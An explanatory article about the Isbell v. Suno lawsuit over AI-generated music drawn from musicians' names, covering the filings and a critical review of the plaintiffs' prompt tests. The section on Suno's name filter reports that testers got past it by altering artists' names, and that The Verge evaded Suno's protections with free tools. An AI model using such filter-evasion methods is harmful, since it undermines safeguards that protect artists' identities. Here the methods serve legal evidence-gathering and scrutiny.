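# The Lawsuit by Jason Isbell and Other Musicians Against Suno over Names, Voices and Identity

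## Suno and the course of the lawsuit

*Isbell v. Suno* is a lawsuit in the federal court in Boston in which musicians accuse the AI music company Suno of using their names and identities commercially without permission. The singer-songwriter Jason Isbell filed it on 31 August 2026 with David Lowery, Guy Forsyth and Eduardo Calle, and 16 more plaintiffs joined in November. The plaintiffs rely on the right of publicity, which under state law lets people control the commercial use of their identity, and on an Illinois biometric privacy law. They make no copyright claim. Suno denies wrongdoing, and as of 30 November 2026 no court had decided who is right.

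### The company and its product

Suno, a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, runs a service that generates music from written prompts. According to Lazarus (2026) in *Fortune*, a user types a prompt and gets a complete song in seconds, without needing to play an instrument or know any music theory. Prompts can be very loose, such as "Make a song that feels like midnight on a rooftop", an example from Suno's *v6 FAQ*, the help page for its current models. Users can also write their own lyrics, upload audio or ask for an instrumental. Each request produces two songs, each with a short written description of its style and a cover image. Isbell and the other musicians treat the description and image as part of what Suno produces from a musician's name.

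Anyone can use Suno's smallest current model, v6-mini, for free. Subscribers to the Pro and Premier plans also get the flagship v6 and a less predictable variant, v6-wild. The plaintiffs' *Class Action Complaint* (2026) notes that subscribers can also steer a song with their own audio, and that Suno purports to give them the right to download the tracks and exploit them commercially. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno faces another allegation of ‘stream-ripping’ from YouTube*, published before the company's latest funding round, reported that subscribers paid up to $30 a month.

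According to Suno's model timeline, the service began in 2023 on the chat platform Discord, and that autumn's V2 model could generate up to one minute and 20 seconds of audio at a time. The lawsuit concerns much newer models, from v4.5 onward, which can generate up to eight minutes at a time. Suno released v4.5 to paying users on 1 May 2025, according to its *V4.5* help page.

| Model | Release | Place in the lawsuit |
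|---|---|---|
| v4.5 | May 2025 | Plaintiffs' first tests, free tier |
| v5 | September 2025 | Plaintiffs' first tests |
| v5.5 | March 2026 | Plaintiffs' first tests, paid tier |
| v6, v6-wild, v6-mini | 9 September 2026 | v6 in the tests for the amended complaint |

The plaintiffs allege that Suno trained v4.5, v5 and v5.5 from scratch, or substantially retrained them, on data that included the plaintiffs' identifying attributes. By their account, each release therefore encoded their identities again. They make the allegation "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a party believes but cannot yet prove.

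Suno's chief product officer, Jack Brody, said that the company trained v6 "entirely from scratch" on different data from its earlier models, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music, BMG* (2026). He said the data combined music licensed from partners with user data. Suno says this user data consists of signals about which of two generated songs a person preferred, not the audio that people upload. Suno launched v6 nine days after the musicians sued and retired all its earlier models at the same time. Users keep their old songs in their libraries, but all new output comes from v6, so outsiders can no longer repeat the original complaint's tests on the models that the plaintiffs used. The plaintiffs' lawyers have copies of the outputs on file.

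In June 2026 Suno announced that it had raised over $400 million at a valuation of $5.4 billion, including the new money. According to Lazarus, that more than doubled the company's value in seven months. Suno says more than 100 million people have used its service. Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026) reports that the company also had more than 2 million paid subscribers, and that its annual recurring revenue had passed $300 million by February.

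The plaintiffs cite Suno's projection of $1 billion in revenue by 2028, which they take from a *Billboard* cover story of March 2026. They argue that the musicians whose identities underlie that revenue will receive none of it unless a court intervenes. The projection is more than three times the February run rate. It also covers Suno's whole business, so it doesn't show how much subscribers pay for the ability to type in a musician's name.

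### The accusation and Suno's answer

The plaintiffs allege that Suno built its models so that entering only a musician's name produces a song, a description and an image that evoke that musician's identity. They also allege that Suno sells this as a product without the musicians' consent.

Suno told Axios that the claims are without merit. Its fullest public answer came before the lawsuit, in July 2026, after hackers exposed some of the company's source code. A spokesperson said then that "we intentionally do not use artist names as a category of training metadata" and that Suno had built filters which "block or prevent" the use of artist, song or album names as prompts. The plaintiffs quote this statement in their complaint and say the claim about blocking is false because Suno accepts the names and responds to them.

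In court, Suno has described the filter a little differently. *Suno Asks Judge to Dismiss Isbell Likeness Suit, Citing First Amendment* (Klein, 2026) reports that, according to Suno's lawyers, users cannot prompt the model with an artist's name directly because the system translates the name into descriptive tags. "Duran Duran", for example, becomes "New wave, Synth-pop, Pop rock". The two descriptions are compatible if replacing a name with tags counts as blocking it, but the difference matters to users, who still get a song when the name is translated but not when the prompt is blocked.

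The musicians filed the complaint on Monday, 31 August 2026, the date on the court's stamp. Stereogum's *Jason Isbell, David Lowery, & More Sue Suno For Violating Rights* (2026), published on 1 September, gives the same date. Several other accounts, including Music Business Worldwide's article on v6, date the filing to 1 September, when much of the press picked up the story.

Most of the claims concern the use of names and the things associated with them, such as an instrument, a manner of playing or a home region, rather than cloned voices. Calle, for example, is a saxophonist, and a suit about singing voices alone would do little for him. The plaintiffs do accuse Suno of storing voiceprints, measured representations of a voice that can identify the singer, and they describe some of the generated vocals as close to the real ones. But they write that none of their claims depends on Suno's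 output reproducing a particular recording, and that this is true even where the imitation is poor. They say they are challenging "Suno's own conduct, not any act by a user".

### From the complaint to the motion to dismiss

The original complaint is 84 pages long and contains 17 counts. Music Business Worldwide highlighted that it makes no copyright claim, since most other suits against Suno rest on copyright. The counts are based on the publicity laws of 14 states and Puerto Rico and on the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), which requires companies to get informed written consent before collecting voiceprints. The plaintiffs ask for damages, the profits from the alleged conduct and an order to stop it. Besides Suno, they are suing "Unknown Defendants", people or firms they hope to identify later.

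The musicians brought the case as a proposed class action, in which a few named plaintiffs ask the court to let them represent many others. It remains "proposed" until a judge certifies the class. Although the claims rest on state law, the case is in federal court because the Class Action Fairness Act of 2005 allows class suits there if the class has at least 100 members, more than $5 million is at stake, and at least one member is a citizen of a different state from a defendant. Boston is the obvious venue because Suno has its headquarters across the river and, the plaintiffs say, directed the scraping, training and marketing from there.

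Suno responded with a motion to dismiss on Tuesday 3 November 2026. Such a motion asks the judge to end the case early, either because the complaint states no valid claim even if all its facts are true, or because these plaintiffs may not bring it. Klein reports Suno's two broadest arguments. The first is that there is "nothing unlawful" about using a musician's name to describe a sound, and that the First Amendment protects the practice. Suno's lawyers compare a prompt to a producer in a studio saying "let's go for something here with more of a Jason Isbell vibe". The second is preemption, the rule that federal copyright law displaces state-law claims equivalent to copyright. The lawyers argue that Congress chose not to protect artistic style, and that publicity suits of this kind would create "a shadow state law IP regime" alongside copyright.

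Suno's motion also challenged the plaintiffs' right to sue, according to *수노 상대 Jason Isbell 집단소송, 원고 4명서 20명으로…기각 신청도 불발* (송, 2026), a Korean-language account that draws on the American trade press. Suno argued that the four musicians lacked standing to sue under the laws of states where they do not live, including Illinois. Standing requires that a plaintiff has personally suffered the injury in question. Suno also argued that the four could not bring claims on behalf of dead musicians because none of them was an heir or represented an estate. If the judge would not dismiss the BIPA claim, Suno asked her to pause it until the end of a separate Illinois case, which the songwriter David Woulard had brought in October 2025.

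Some of these arguments suit a motion to dismiss better than others. At this stage, a judge ordinarily accepts the facts the plaintiffs allege. Suno's account of how its software turns names into tags contradicts the complaint, and a judge would normally leave that conflict until both sides have produced evidence. Preemption and standing are mostly questions of law, which a judge can often settle from the written filings. The free-speech argument falls in between because it depends partly on what Suno does with a name.

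### The amended complaint and the order of 25 November

The plaintiffs responded to the motion to dismiss with an amended complaint. Federal rules gave them 21 days after the motion to amend without permission from Suno or the court, and they filed on the last day, 24 November. They added 16 plaintiffs, for a total of 20. Costa (2026), in *The Chicks Join Jason Isbell's Class Action Against Suno*, led with the best-known of them, the country trio. The new plaintiffs' home states mattered more to the motion to dismiss than their fame, because they included ten states that the original four plaintiffs did not cover, among them Illinois. Two of the new plaintiffs are the surviving spouses of musicians who have died.

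In the amended complaint, the plaintiffs also state that they entered every musician's name from the original complaint into v6, and that the new model accepted each one and produced a matching result. Without those tests, Suno could have answered that the whole dispute concerned models it no longer offers. Costa says that a claim about a specific version directs attention to what the product on sale does now, which is harder to prove than what went into its training but also matters more.

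A day later, on 25 November, Judge Angel Kelley denied Suno's motion. Houghton (2026), in *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal*, reported that Kelley did so "in light of the new filing", which suggests a procedural step rather than a ruling on the merits of the musicians' claims. Some coverage nevertheless treated the denial as a victory for the musicians. Houghton wrote of Kelley "keeping the case alive" and concluded that name-based prompting was becoming a major legal liability for AI companies.

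An amended complaint replaces the original. Once the plaintiffs filed theirs, Suno's motion became moot, because a ruling on the old complaint would have decided nothing. Judges routinely clear such motions from the docket. In an unrelated case in May 2026, Judge R. Brooke Jackson (2026) disposed of one in two sentences, and the only reason he gave was that a newer complaint had superseded the one the motion challenged. In another, a dispute over YouTube takedowns, a United States District Court terminated a motion as moot after the plaintiff amended under the same rule that Isbell and the others used.

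The wording of Kelley's order would settle the matter, but the order was not public when the first reports appeared. The trade site Digital Music News broke the news, saying that it had exclusively learned the order's initial contents and would analyse the decision in detail later. According to 송, the site also reported that the order refers specifically to the amended complaint. That detail and the timing both favour the procedural reading. Kelley is unlikely to have rejected the free-speech and preemption arguments within a day of receiving a complaint that added 16 plaintiffs, before Suno had responded to it.

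Suno has lost a motion to dismiss on the substance in another case, *Justice v. Suno*, a copyright suit by independent artists. According to Music Business Worldwide, Judge Saylor gave reasons for rejecting the company's argument that the plaintiffs had to identify specific infringing songs at the outset. No comparable reasoning from Kelley has come to light.

Suno could still move to dismiss again after such an order. The new plaintiffs weaken the objections about residence and heirs but do not affect the free speech and preemption arguments, which Suno could repeat almost word for word. A defendant ordinarily has 14 days to respond to an amended complaint, so Suno has until 8 December 2026 unless the judge allows more time. Houghton's article of 30 November reports Suno's position that the claims lack merit but does not mention a renewed motion or a schedule.

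## The musicians who are suing

The four musicians who filed the lawsuit in August live in Tennessee, Georgia, Texas and Florida and have very different careers. Isbell is a star of Americana, a genre that mixes country, folk and rock. Lowery leads two rock bands, Forsyth is a blues musician little known outside the genre, and Calle plays saxophone, often on other people's records. The 16 plaintiffs who joined in November include a country act that fills arenas, a techno producer and two widows.

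### The four who filed

The case is named after Jason Isbell, the best-known singer among the plaintiffs. The *Class Action Complaint* tells his life story before making any legal argument. Isbell grew up in Green Hill, Alabama, near the Muscle Shoals studios where Aretha Franklin and the Rolling Stones recorded, and session players from the area mentored him. He played the Grand Ole Opry, Nashville's long-running country music show, at 16 and joined the rock band Drive-By Truckers at 22. The band let him go during a long struggle with addiction. He got sober in 2012, released the album *Southeastern* a year later and has won six Grammys since.

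The plaintiffs write that Suno could take in everything that identifies Isbell as an artist in less time than it takes to read the paragraph about him. That comparison is rhetoric, but his biography also has a legal use, because several of the publicity laws in the case protect only identities with commercial value. Isbell should have little trouble proving that his has some.

Isbell had tried to control how his performances were used long before this case. In *Jason Isbell Leads New Class Action Lawsuit Against Suno AI*, the country music blogger Trigger (2026) describes him as a strong proponent of copyright who doesn't allow phones at many of his shows and aggressively polices social media posts that contain his music.

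David Lowery, the singer of Camper Van Beethoven and Cracker, has sued music companies before and has campaigned over musicians' pay for more than a decade. In 2012 he published an open letter to an intern at the American broadcaster NPR, who had written that she owned about 11,000 songs but had bought only 15 CDs. Lowery replied that people willingly paid for devices and internet connections while the musicians got nothing. A year later he published a royalty statement from the online radio service Pandora showing $16.89 for more than a million plays of Cracker's song "Low". That figure was only his share of the songwriting royalties, and Pandora paid separately for the recording.

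In December 2015 Lowery sued Spotify for up to $150 million, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Jason Isbell and David Lowery are suing Suno in a class action*. He accused the company of failing to pay mechanical royalties, which songwriters earn when a service copies their compositions. The court combined his case with a similar one by the singer-songwriter Melissa Ferrick. Spotify settled in 2017 for $43.45 million plus future royalties, and a judge approved the deal the following year.

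In another of Lowery's class actions, against the streaming service Rhapsody, the songwriters who submitted claims received only about $53,000 in total, while the trial court awarded their lawyers $1.7 million. In 2023 a federal appeals court threw out the fee award because it was far too large for what the songwriters had received. Both of these cases were about copyright in songs. American law sets a royalty rate for that, so the parties could estimate what the services owed, but it sets no rate for typing a musician's name into a prompt.

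The original complaint's example for Lowery came from the prompt "Camper Van Beethoven", the name of a band with several members. Suno could argue that the result evokes the group rather than Lowery personally.

*Suno steals Artist Identities, Jason Isbell wants to stop it* (Houghton, 2026) describes Guy Forsyth as a Texas blues singer-songwriter and multi-instrumentalist. He co-founded the Austin band Asylum Street Spankers in the 1990s. The plaintiffs allege that Suno "distilled the identities of millions of musicians", and most of a group that large would have careers closer to Forsyth's than to Isbell's. If Suno's model connects even Forsyth's name with the blues, that supports the claim that it does the same for many working musicians. But Forsyth may find it harder than Isbell to prove that his name has commercial value or that Suno gained anything by responding to it.

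Eduardo Calle, who performs as Ed Calle, raises the hardest legal question of the four musicians. The complaint credits him with more than 1,700 albums and roughly 10,000 singles, including work on Grammy-winning albums by Frank Sinatra, Gloria Estefan and Arturo Sandoval. It also calls him a Grammy winner, but the only award it names is a 2015 Latin Grammy, which comes from a different academy than the Grammys.

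Calle is known as a saxophonist, so his claim tests whether an instrumentalist has a legally protected musical identity. The plaintiffs argue that an instrumentalist's or composer's recognisable persona "identifies the person no less than a voice does". This argument is more convincing for a bandleader with a distinctive sound than for a session musician. People may have heard Calle on a Gloria Estefan record without knowing who was playing. The plaintiffs themselves write that the session players who mentored Isbell received little public credit. Calle's name is therefore a safer basis for his claim than his saxophone tone, since the prompt contained only his name.

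### The sixteen who joined

송 lists all 16 new plaintiffs. Each of the three members of The Chicks counts as one, so "The Chicks and 15 others" at the top of Houghton's report on the amended complaint overstates the total by two.

| New plaintiff | Known for |
|---|---|
| Martie Maguire, Natalie Maines, Emily Strayer | The country trio The Chicks |
| Andrew Choi | Songs under the name St. Lenox |
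| Julia Colón Craig | Widow of the salsa bandleader Willie Colón |
| Carl Craig | Detroit techno producer |
| Phil Elverum | The music project Mount Eerie |
| Ezra Furman | Singer-songwriter |
| David Longstreth | Founder of the band Dirty Projectors |
| Lydia Loveless | Singer-songwriter |
| Laurel Massé | Founding member of the vocal group The Manhattan Transfer |
| Joyce Moore | Widow of Sam Moore of the soul duo Sam & Dave |
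| Franz Nicolay | Keyboardist of the rock band The Hold Steady |
| William Pollak | Soul singer under the name Billy Price |
| Kealiʻi Reichel | Hawaiian singer and chanter |
| Ike Reilly | Rock singer-songwriter |

The new plaintiffs live in Illinois, California, New York, Michigan, Ohio, Pennsylvania, Washington, Massachusetts, New Jersey and Hawaii, according to 송, who gives a specific state only for Reilly, Illinois. The amended complaint adds that Reilly recorded vocals there, which matters for the claim under the state's biometric privacy law. The backgrounds of some others suggest where they live, though their legal residences may be elsewhere. Craig belongs to Detroit's techno scene, Price to Pittsburgh's soul scene and Reichel to Hawaiian music, while Elverum has long worked in Washington and Loveless comes from Ohio.

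Before the Chicks became plaintiffs, the original complaint used them as a test example, alongside artists such as Buddy Guy and Mavis Staples. It described two songs that Suno produced from the band's name, and how someone with a paid account could save the vocals from one and use them to sing Ford's advertising jingle. Less than three months later, all three members joined the suit as individuals, and the amended complaint adds tests using their individual names. This helps with the problem that Lowery's example raised, because the plaintiffs no longer have to rely on the band's name alone.

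Most of the other well-known musicians cited as examples have not joined the lawsuit. The original complaint mentions Guy, Staples, Tom Waits and Taylor Swift, but none of them is a plaintiff. Neither is the jazz composer Maria Schneider, whom the complaint describes as a prominent voice against appropriated music. Being cited as an example therefore doesn't mean that a musician supports the lawsuit.

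The widows of Colón and Moore are suing as heirs. Moore died in January 2025, before Suno released any of the models in the lawsuit, so his widow's claim depends entirely on rights that continue after death. Colón died in February 2026, after Suno released v4.5 and v5 but the month before it released v5.5, so the claim over his identity could cover time both before and after his death.

Sam Moore had brought his own publicity claim against the makers of *Soul Men*, a 2008 film comedy about two estranged soul singers, arguing that they had used his identity. A federal appeals court ruled against him in 2013, largely because the film added so much creative material. Suno could make a similar argument about its songs, though a film with a script and characters is a different kind of work from a song generated from a two-word prompt.

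Costa thinks that the new names change whom the case can claim to represent. Until then, songwriters and independent artists had largely driven it. Arena audiences have sung along to The Chicks for 30 years, and Colón helped to define salsa. Carl Craig, a producer of electronic music, raises the same question as Calle about musicians whom listeners don't recognise by their singing. This variety helps the plaintiffs argue that Suno's response to names is systematic. It could also make the class harder to certify, since a judge will ask whether a techno producer and a vocal trio have enough in common to be part of one case.

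### Their reasons and their lawyers

News reports on the August filing, including those by Music Business Worldwide, Stereogum and Trigger, quote the complaint rather than the musicians, so the reasons on record are the ones the lawyers wrote on the musicians' behalf. Trigger credits the most quoted line, about musicians resisting "the premise that resistance is futile", to the lawyer Alan D. Rose. The line refers to the Borg, the *Star Trek* villains who absorb other beings into a collective mind, and the complaint opens and closes with the comparison.

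The plaintiffs say that Suno's conduct has cost them licensing and endorsement income and made their identities less distinctive and less valuable. They also object to losing control over what people associate them with commercially. The Ford jingle shows how an imitation of a singer could advertise a car without the singer's consent. The complaint includes no example of such an advertisement made outside the plaintiffs' own tests.

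In the complaint, the plaintiffs also explain why musicians are suing rather than record companies. Many performers have sold the rights to their recordings, so they may have no copyright claim. The plaintiffs say performers keep the right to their identity unless they license it separately, usually for merchandise. They also say they do not claim to own country, Americana or any other genre and do not want to stop anyone, "human or machine", from making such music.

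Two law firms represent them. Rose works at one, Rose Law Partners in Boston. The other, Korein Tillery, specialises in class actions and handles the case from Chicago. Its lawyers on the complaint are George Zelcs, Marc Wallenstein, Audrey Austin and Lucy Prather. The original complaint emphasised musicians it connects with Chicago, including Buddy Guy, the punk and country musician Jon Langford and the rappers Common and Chief Keef, although none of the four plaintiffs lived in Illinois. The lawyers presumably had the Illinois biometric law in mind, and Reilly, who lives in the state, later joined as a plaintiff.

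### Musicians who work with such tools

The R&B singer Mary J. Blige has appeared in a commercial for Suno, and other musicians work with the company and have explained why. Stereogum left out those other musicians when it joked, at the start of its report on the lawsuit, that everyone hates Suno "except Mary J. Blige for some reason".

The hip-hop producer Timbaland became an adviser to Suno in October 2024 and said he wanted AI to work for artists rather than against them. Telisha Jones, a poet from Mississippi, uses Suno to turn her lyrics into songs by a virtual singer called Xania Monet, an act that won a record deal in 2025. Jones has described AI as a tool and compared it to an instrument. A Suno spokesperson similarly defended the service, saying it exists "to help people create new, original music, not to trade on anyone's name", according to Houghton.

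None of this rebuts the plaintiffs' main complaint. Jones can turn a poem into a song without typing "Jason Isbell", and Suno could keep serving users like her even if it rejected musicians' names altogether. So these musicians and the plaintiffs disagree less than it first appears.

The Canadian musician Grimes has gone further than either of them. In 2023 she invited anyone to use her voice in AI-generated songs in return for half the royalties on successful ones, and said she liked the idea of ending copyright. But she chose to take part and set a price, and the plaintiffs say Suno gave them no chance to do either. They draw the same contrast with Udio, a competitor of Suno that has announced a service in which users can make songs with the voices of artists who opt in. Udio says it will credit and pay those artists.

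## What Suno produces when given a musician's name

The plaintiffs' main evidence is a set of tests on Suno. In the simplest kind, the tester typed only a musician's name into the prompt box and pressed "Create". The plaintiffs compared the results of this name-only prompt (a song, a written description and a cover image) with the real musician. They reason that because the prompt contained only the name, any resemblance to the musician must come from how Suno designed and trained its product.

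The *Class Action Complaint* describes results for 21 musicians and bands, and the plaintiffs say their lawyers have dozens more examples on file. The results show fairly clearly that Suno connects many names with the right kind of music. It is much harder to tell whether the songs imitate the particular musician, because most would also suit other people in the same genre.

### The tests on the earlier models

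The table covers the four original plaintiffs and two other acts. The quoted words in the fourth column come from Suno's descriptions of the songs.

| Prompt | Model | Song | Description | Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Isbell | v5 | "Paper Bell" | "contemporary Americana singer-songwriter with fingerpicked acoustic guitar" | Paper bell, church and trees |
| Camper Van Beethoven (Lowery's band) | v5.5 | "Pull Over Where the Wheat" | Quirky "late-1980s alternative rock" with some accordion and fiddle | Map with a castle |
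| Guy Forsyth | Not stated | "Guy Forsyth" | "Blues-rock with a swampy mid-tempo shuffle" | Smoky room with a single light |
| Ed Calle | v5 | Two songs, both "Ed Calle" | "latin jazz with a swinging mambo pulse" | Saxophone in the shadow of palm trees |
| Buddy Guy | v4.5 | "South Side Shuffle" | "raw electric Chicago blues vibe" | Smoky stage with an electric guitar |
| Buddy Guy | v5.5 | "Stone Blues in My Shoes" | Slow electric Chicago blues with overdriven guitar | Kitchen with a suitcase at the door |
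| The Chicks | v5 | "Tailgate Dust" | Country-pop with "fiddle snaps" | Boots on a wood floor |
| The Chicks | v5.5 | "Feather Count" | Country-pop with "bright fiddle lifts" | Wood-frame house in the country |

The Isbell test got the most press. According to Music Business Worldwide, the plaintiffs say that "Paper Bell" imitated his "characteristic clear male vocals and country twang". ROMBO Magazine's *Jason Isbell, Other Musicians Sue Suno for Training AI on Artist Identities* (2026) and Bland (2026), in *Jason Isbell Sues Suno Alleging AI System Is Using Musicians’ Identities*, also describe the song, but both rely on the complaint, so the three articles report a single test. A clear male voice with a twang would fit many Americana singers. The image is even weaker evidence because it only illustrates the title, and the bell in the title may come from the spelling of Isbell's surname.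 Suno also seems to use the word "paper" often in titles. It titled a song for Taylor Swift "Paper Crown" and pieces for the jazz composer Maria Schneider "Paper Kite Suite" and "Paper Swans".

The description for Camper Van Beethoven is more specific, and includes "quirky", the late 1980s and an accordion. A text generator might get "quirky" from the band's odd name, but the name doesn't suggest an accordion or the late 1980s, when the band made its best-known records. The plaintiffs compare the description with a 1988 *New York Times* review that praised the band's whimsy and folksy sound.

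Forsyth's result is useful because he is the least famous of the four. Nothing in the words "Guy Forsyth" suggests blues, so Suno probably had some information about him. But the description would fit many blues-rock singers. The plaintiffs also link the picture of a smoky room to a show that Forsyth played in Austin in October 2023. Suno's v4.5 picture for Buddy Guy was a smoky stage, so the smoky room is more likely to be Suno's stock image of a blues club.

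Calle's Spanish surname alone might lead to Latin jazz, but wouldn't lead to a saxophone. One of the two descriptions mentions "ad-lib sax stabs between lines", which implies a saxophone playing in the gaps between a singer's lines. Calle is known for similar session work, though many other players do it too.

Buddy Guy is the only artist in the table for whom the plaintiffs claim a close vocal match. They say the voice on "Stone Blues in My Shoes" has the timbre, register and phrasing of his recordings, such as "Damn Right, I've Got the Blues". They ran the same prompt on two models, v4.5 and v5.5, and both returned electric Chicago blues with a male singer. A free account produced two complete songs from v4.5 but only two previews from v5.5, because only subscribers could hear the full v5.5 songs.

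With The Chicks, both models produced a prominent fiddle and layered female harmonies, which suit the trio. The lyrics of "Feather Count" are less convincing because lines such as "Chicks, chicks, you got me humming" use the band's name as an ordinary word for women. The plaintiffs saved the vocals from this song and used them to generate a jingle for the fast-food chain Popeyes as well as the one for Ford. Suno can evidently keep a generated voice consistent across songs, but that doesn't show that the voice is that of Natalie Maines, the trio's lead singer.

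### The tests on v6

송 gives the fullest account of what v6 produced in the tests for the amended complaint. This second round is better evidence than the first in one respect, because the plaintiffs reused the names they had chosen in August, before Suno released v6, and so could not pick the names that worked best on it. They could still choose among the songs for each name, and they decided themselves what counted as a match.

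They also tried names of musicians who had since joined the suit. For "Franz Nicolay", Suno produced an accordion-led song, which it described as theatrical folk-punk with an element of cabaret. The song fits Nicolay better than it fits The Hold Steady, the straightforward rock band that made him known. Nicolay also plays accordion and used to belong to a punk band with a strong cabaret streak.

The names of individual members of The Chicks gave similar results. Suno produced a song with rolling banjo for "Emily Strayer", and a Texas country song and another it called "Fiddle Dance" for "Martie Maguire". Strayer plays the banjo and Maguire the fiddle, so Suno seems to link each name to the woman's own instrument, not only to the band's genre.

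The prompt "Willie Colon", typed without the accent, repeatedly produced salsa built around the trombone, which was Colón's instrument. Some of the songs had titles that referred to him, and the lyrics included his name with the accent restored. The accent, which Houghton also singles out, is the least telling detail because Colón is a common Spanish surname, and any competent program writing Spanish lyrics would spell it correctly even if it had no information about the musician. The trombone is better evidence, since a salsa band can just as well feature trumpets or piano.

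Suno says it trained v6 on licensed music, but Campbell (2026) reports in *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* that the two record companies dispute this. If Suno is right, v6 can't have learned how a musician sounds from recordings outside those licences. It could still have facts about the musician from text, such as which instrument she plays, and such facts would be enough to explain the v6 results for Strayer, Maguire and Nicolay.

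### The name filter

Suno checks prompts for artist names, and its response to them has changed. The plaintiffs reproduce an image from a video uploaded in February 2026, in which a user entered "foo fighters". Suno refused to generate anything, told the user "we don't reference specific artists on Suno" and asked them to change the prompt.

By the time of the lawsuit, Suno was replacing musicians' names in prompts instead of refusing them. A pop-up told users that "we've replaced your prompt with similar styles you might like". For Taylor Swift, it offered pop, country, country pop and synth-pop. The plaintiffs suspect a commercial motive, since a user who gets a song is more likely to stay than one who gets an error message. Suno could reply that replacing an artist's name with a genre is roughly what such a filter should do.

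The filter also let through more than half of the 21 names in the original complaint unaltered, including those of all four plaintiffs or their bands. For most of the others, including Swift, Bruno Mars and Bad Bunny, the plaintiffs got past the filter by altering the name. This suggests that Suno relied on a list of names that covered the biggest stars better than working musicians. Such a list would explain how Suno could describe its filter as effective while Forsyth's name still produced a blues song.

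Suno changed its product before it changed its public statements. According to ROMBO Magazine, Suno was still telling the press in early September, after the pop-up had appeared, that it blocked prompts for specific artists, as it had said in July. Only in November did its lawyers and a spokesperson speak of turning names into descriptions. Suno says it doesn't label its training music with artists' names. According to AI Musicpreneur, Jack Brody explained that teaching a model those names would push it towards copying the artists.

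The plaintiffs argue that the pop-up itself proves their point, because Suno must recognise a musician to offer a substitute. That is true, but Suno could do this with a list that pairs each name with a few genres, even if its model had not learned what Taylor Swift sounds like.

The plaintiffs' tests with the name of the salsa singer Héctor Lavoe allow a rough comparison between a name that Suno's filter caught and an altered form that it missed. Suno rejected the unaltered name and then, without a new prompt, produced a salsa song called "Baila sin Miedo", whose vocals the plaintiffs say imitate Lavoe's bright, slightly nasal voice. The altered name got through and also produced salsa. The two songs have very similar descriptions, which both mention congas, brass punches and tumbao, a rhythmic pattern common in salsa. If the model that made the first song received only a style, then a style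 was enough to produce a voice that the plaintiffs hear as Lavoe's. Bright, nasal singing is common in salsa, so the resemblance they hear may be weaker evidence of imitation than they think.

Suno's account of translation can't be complete either. The name "Willie Colon" turned up in the lyrics, so v6 can't have replaced it with tags such as "salsa" and discarded it. At least the part of the system that writes the words must still have had the name. Suno may mean only that the name doesn't guide the sound, which is a narrower claim than saying that users can't prompt with names.

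### Genre or person

Most of the outputs match a genre at least as well as they match a person, most clearly in the images. Palm trees appear on the covers for Calle, Snoop Dogg and the Hawaiian singer Israel Kamakawiwoʻole. The cover for the Chicks shows a pair of boots, and the one for Jon Langford, a Welsh-born punk who plays alternative country in Chicago, shows an old boot on a cracked road. The plaintiffs treat each picture as a reference to the musician, but they had whole careers of videos, album covers and concerts to search for something similar, so they were likely to find a match for almost any picture.

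The descriptions for some lesser-known acts are harder to dismiss. Suno described its song for Langford as alternative country with a "punky gallop". The name of the Florida band Less Than Jake produced ska-punk, and "Maria Schneider Orchestra" produced spacious jazz for a large ensemble. A program with no information about the musicians would be unlikely to produce such narrow styles by chance, although the descriptions still match only the musicians' styles.

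The outputs for Michael Jackson point most clearly to one person. An altered form of his name produced two songs called "Glovebox Moonwalk", with both the glove and the dance in the lyrics and a white glove on the cover. No description of 1980s pop-funk would include a white glove. (Bland says the glove came from entering the song title "Smooth Criminal", but that prompt produced a different song and, on another run, a picture of a man in a white suit.) These references are all in words and pictures, and someone who had read about Jackson but never heard him could have come up with them, so they don't show that Suno's audio model imitates his voice. They may still help the plaintiffs, since most of the claims don't depend on a cloned voice.

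The most interesting example involving an actual voice is that of Tom Waits. Given an altered form of his name, v4.5 produced a song called "Gravel in Your Coffee", which Suno described as "half-sung, half-growled" with a "carnival-after-closing" feel. Few singers fit that description as well as Waits, and the plaintiffs say that v5.5 came noticeably closer to his voice. But a user could also type "growling blues singer, carnival mood" without naming anyone, and the plaintiffs don't report what Suno does with such a prompt.

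The main weakness of the tests is that the plaintiffs do not compare the results for real names with results for invented names or plain descriptions of a genre. Their closest comparison is between two Chicago rappers, Common and Chief Keef. The songs Suno produced for Common were reflective, with soul samples, and the one for Chief Keef was bleak and menacing. This rules out the possibility that Suno gives every Chicago rapper the same label. But the two men work in different subgenres, and Chief Keef helped popularise drill, the harsher one, so a subgenre tag for each would be enough to produce the difference.

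The plaintiffs' lawyers also had an incentive to pick the best examples, and the plaintiffs call the published tests a "subset". They don't say how many names failed or how many songs sounded nothing like the musician. If, hypothetically, one song in ten sounded strikingly like the named musician by chance, a tester who generated 20 songs would have an 88% chance of getting at least one such match to put in a complaint. Separate runs of "Mavis Staples" on v5 each produced gospel-soul songs called "Sunday Shoes", so the link between her name and gospel doesn't look like luck. The plaintiffs show no similar repeated results for their claims about vocal resemblance.

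The plaintiffs also did not report any blind listening tests. The people who thought "Stone Blues in My Shoes" sounded like Buddy Guy apparently knew that his name had been entered into Suno, and listeners tend to hear a likeness when they expect one.

According to AI Directory, The Verge tested Suno independently and found that users could easily get around its protections with free tools and closely imitate popular songs, including one connected with Beyoncé. This supports the plaintiffs' view that Suno's filters are weak. But The Verge was trying to imitate particular songs, so its results don't show whether a singer's name is enough to produce that singer's voice.

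### A test that could tell them apart

A better test would start with musicians who share a narrow style, such as Buddy Guy and three other singers of electric Chicago blues. The testers would decide in advance to generate, say, 100 songs from each of four prompts: Guy's name, a plain description of the style, an invented name and the name of one of the other three singers. They would keep every song and record every refusal. They would remove the titles, the pictures and any lyrics that revealed the name. Listeners who know all four singers but haven't seen the prompts would then say which singer each song most resembles. A listener guessing at random would choose Guy 25% of the time.

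The figures below are invented. They compare how often listeners might choose Guy if Suno supplied only the genre with how often they might choose him if it imitated him.

| Prompt | Suno supplies only the genre | Suno imitates the person |
|---|---|---|
| Buddy Guy's name | 31% | 68% |
| Description of the style | 30% | 30% |
| Invented name | 25% | 25% |
| Name of another of the four singers | 30% | 11% |

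The main comparison is between the first two rows. With 400 answers for each prompt, chance could easily produce a gap of six percentage points, or somewhat more if several people judge the same song. A one-point gap could therefore be chance, but a 38-point gap would be strong evidence of imitation. The invented name would show how much a name's sound or apparent origin affects Suno's output, which matters for musicians such as Calle and Colón.

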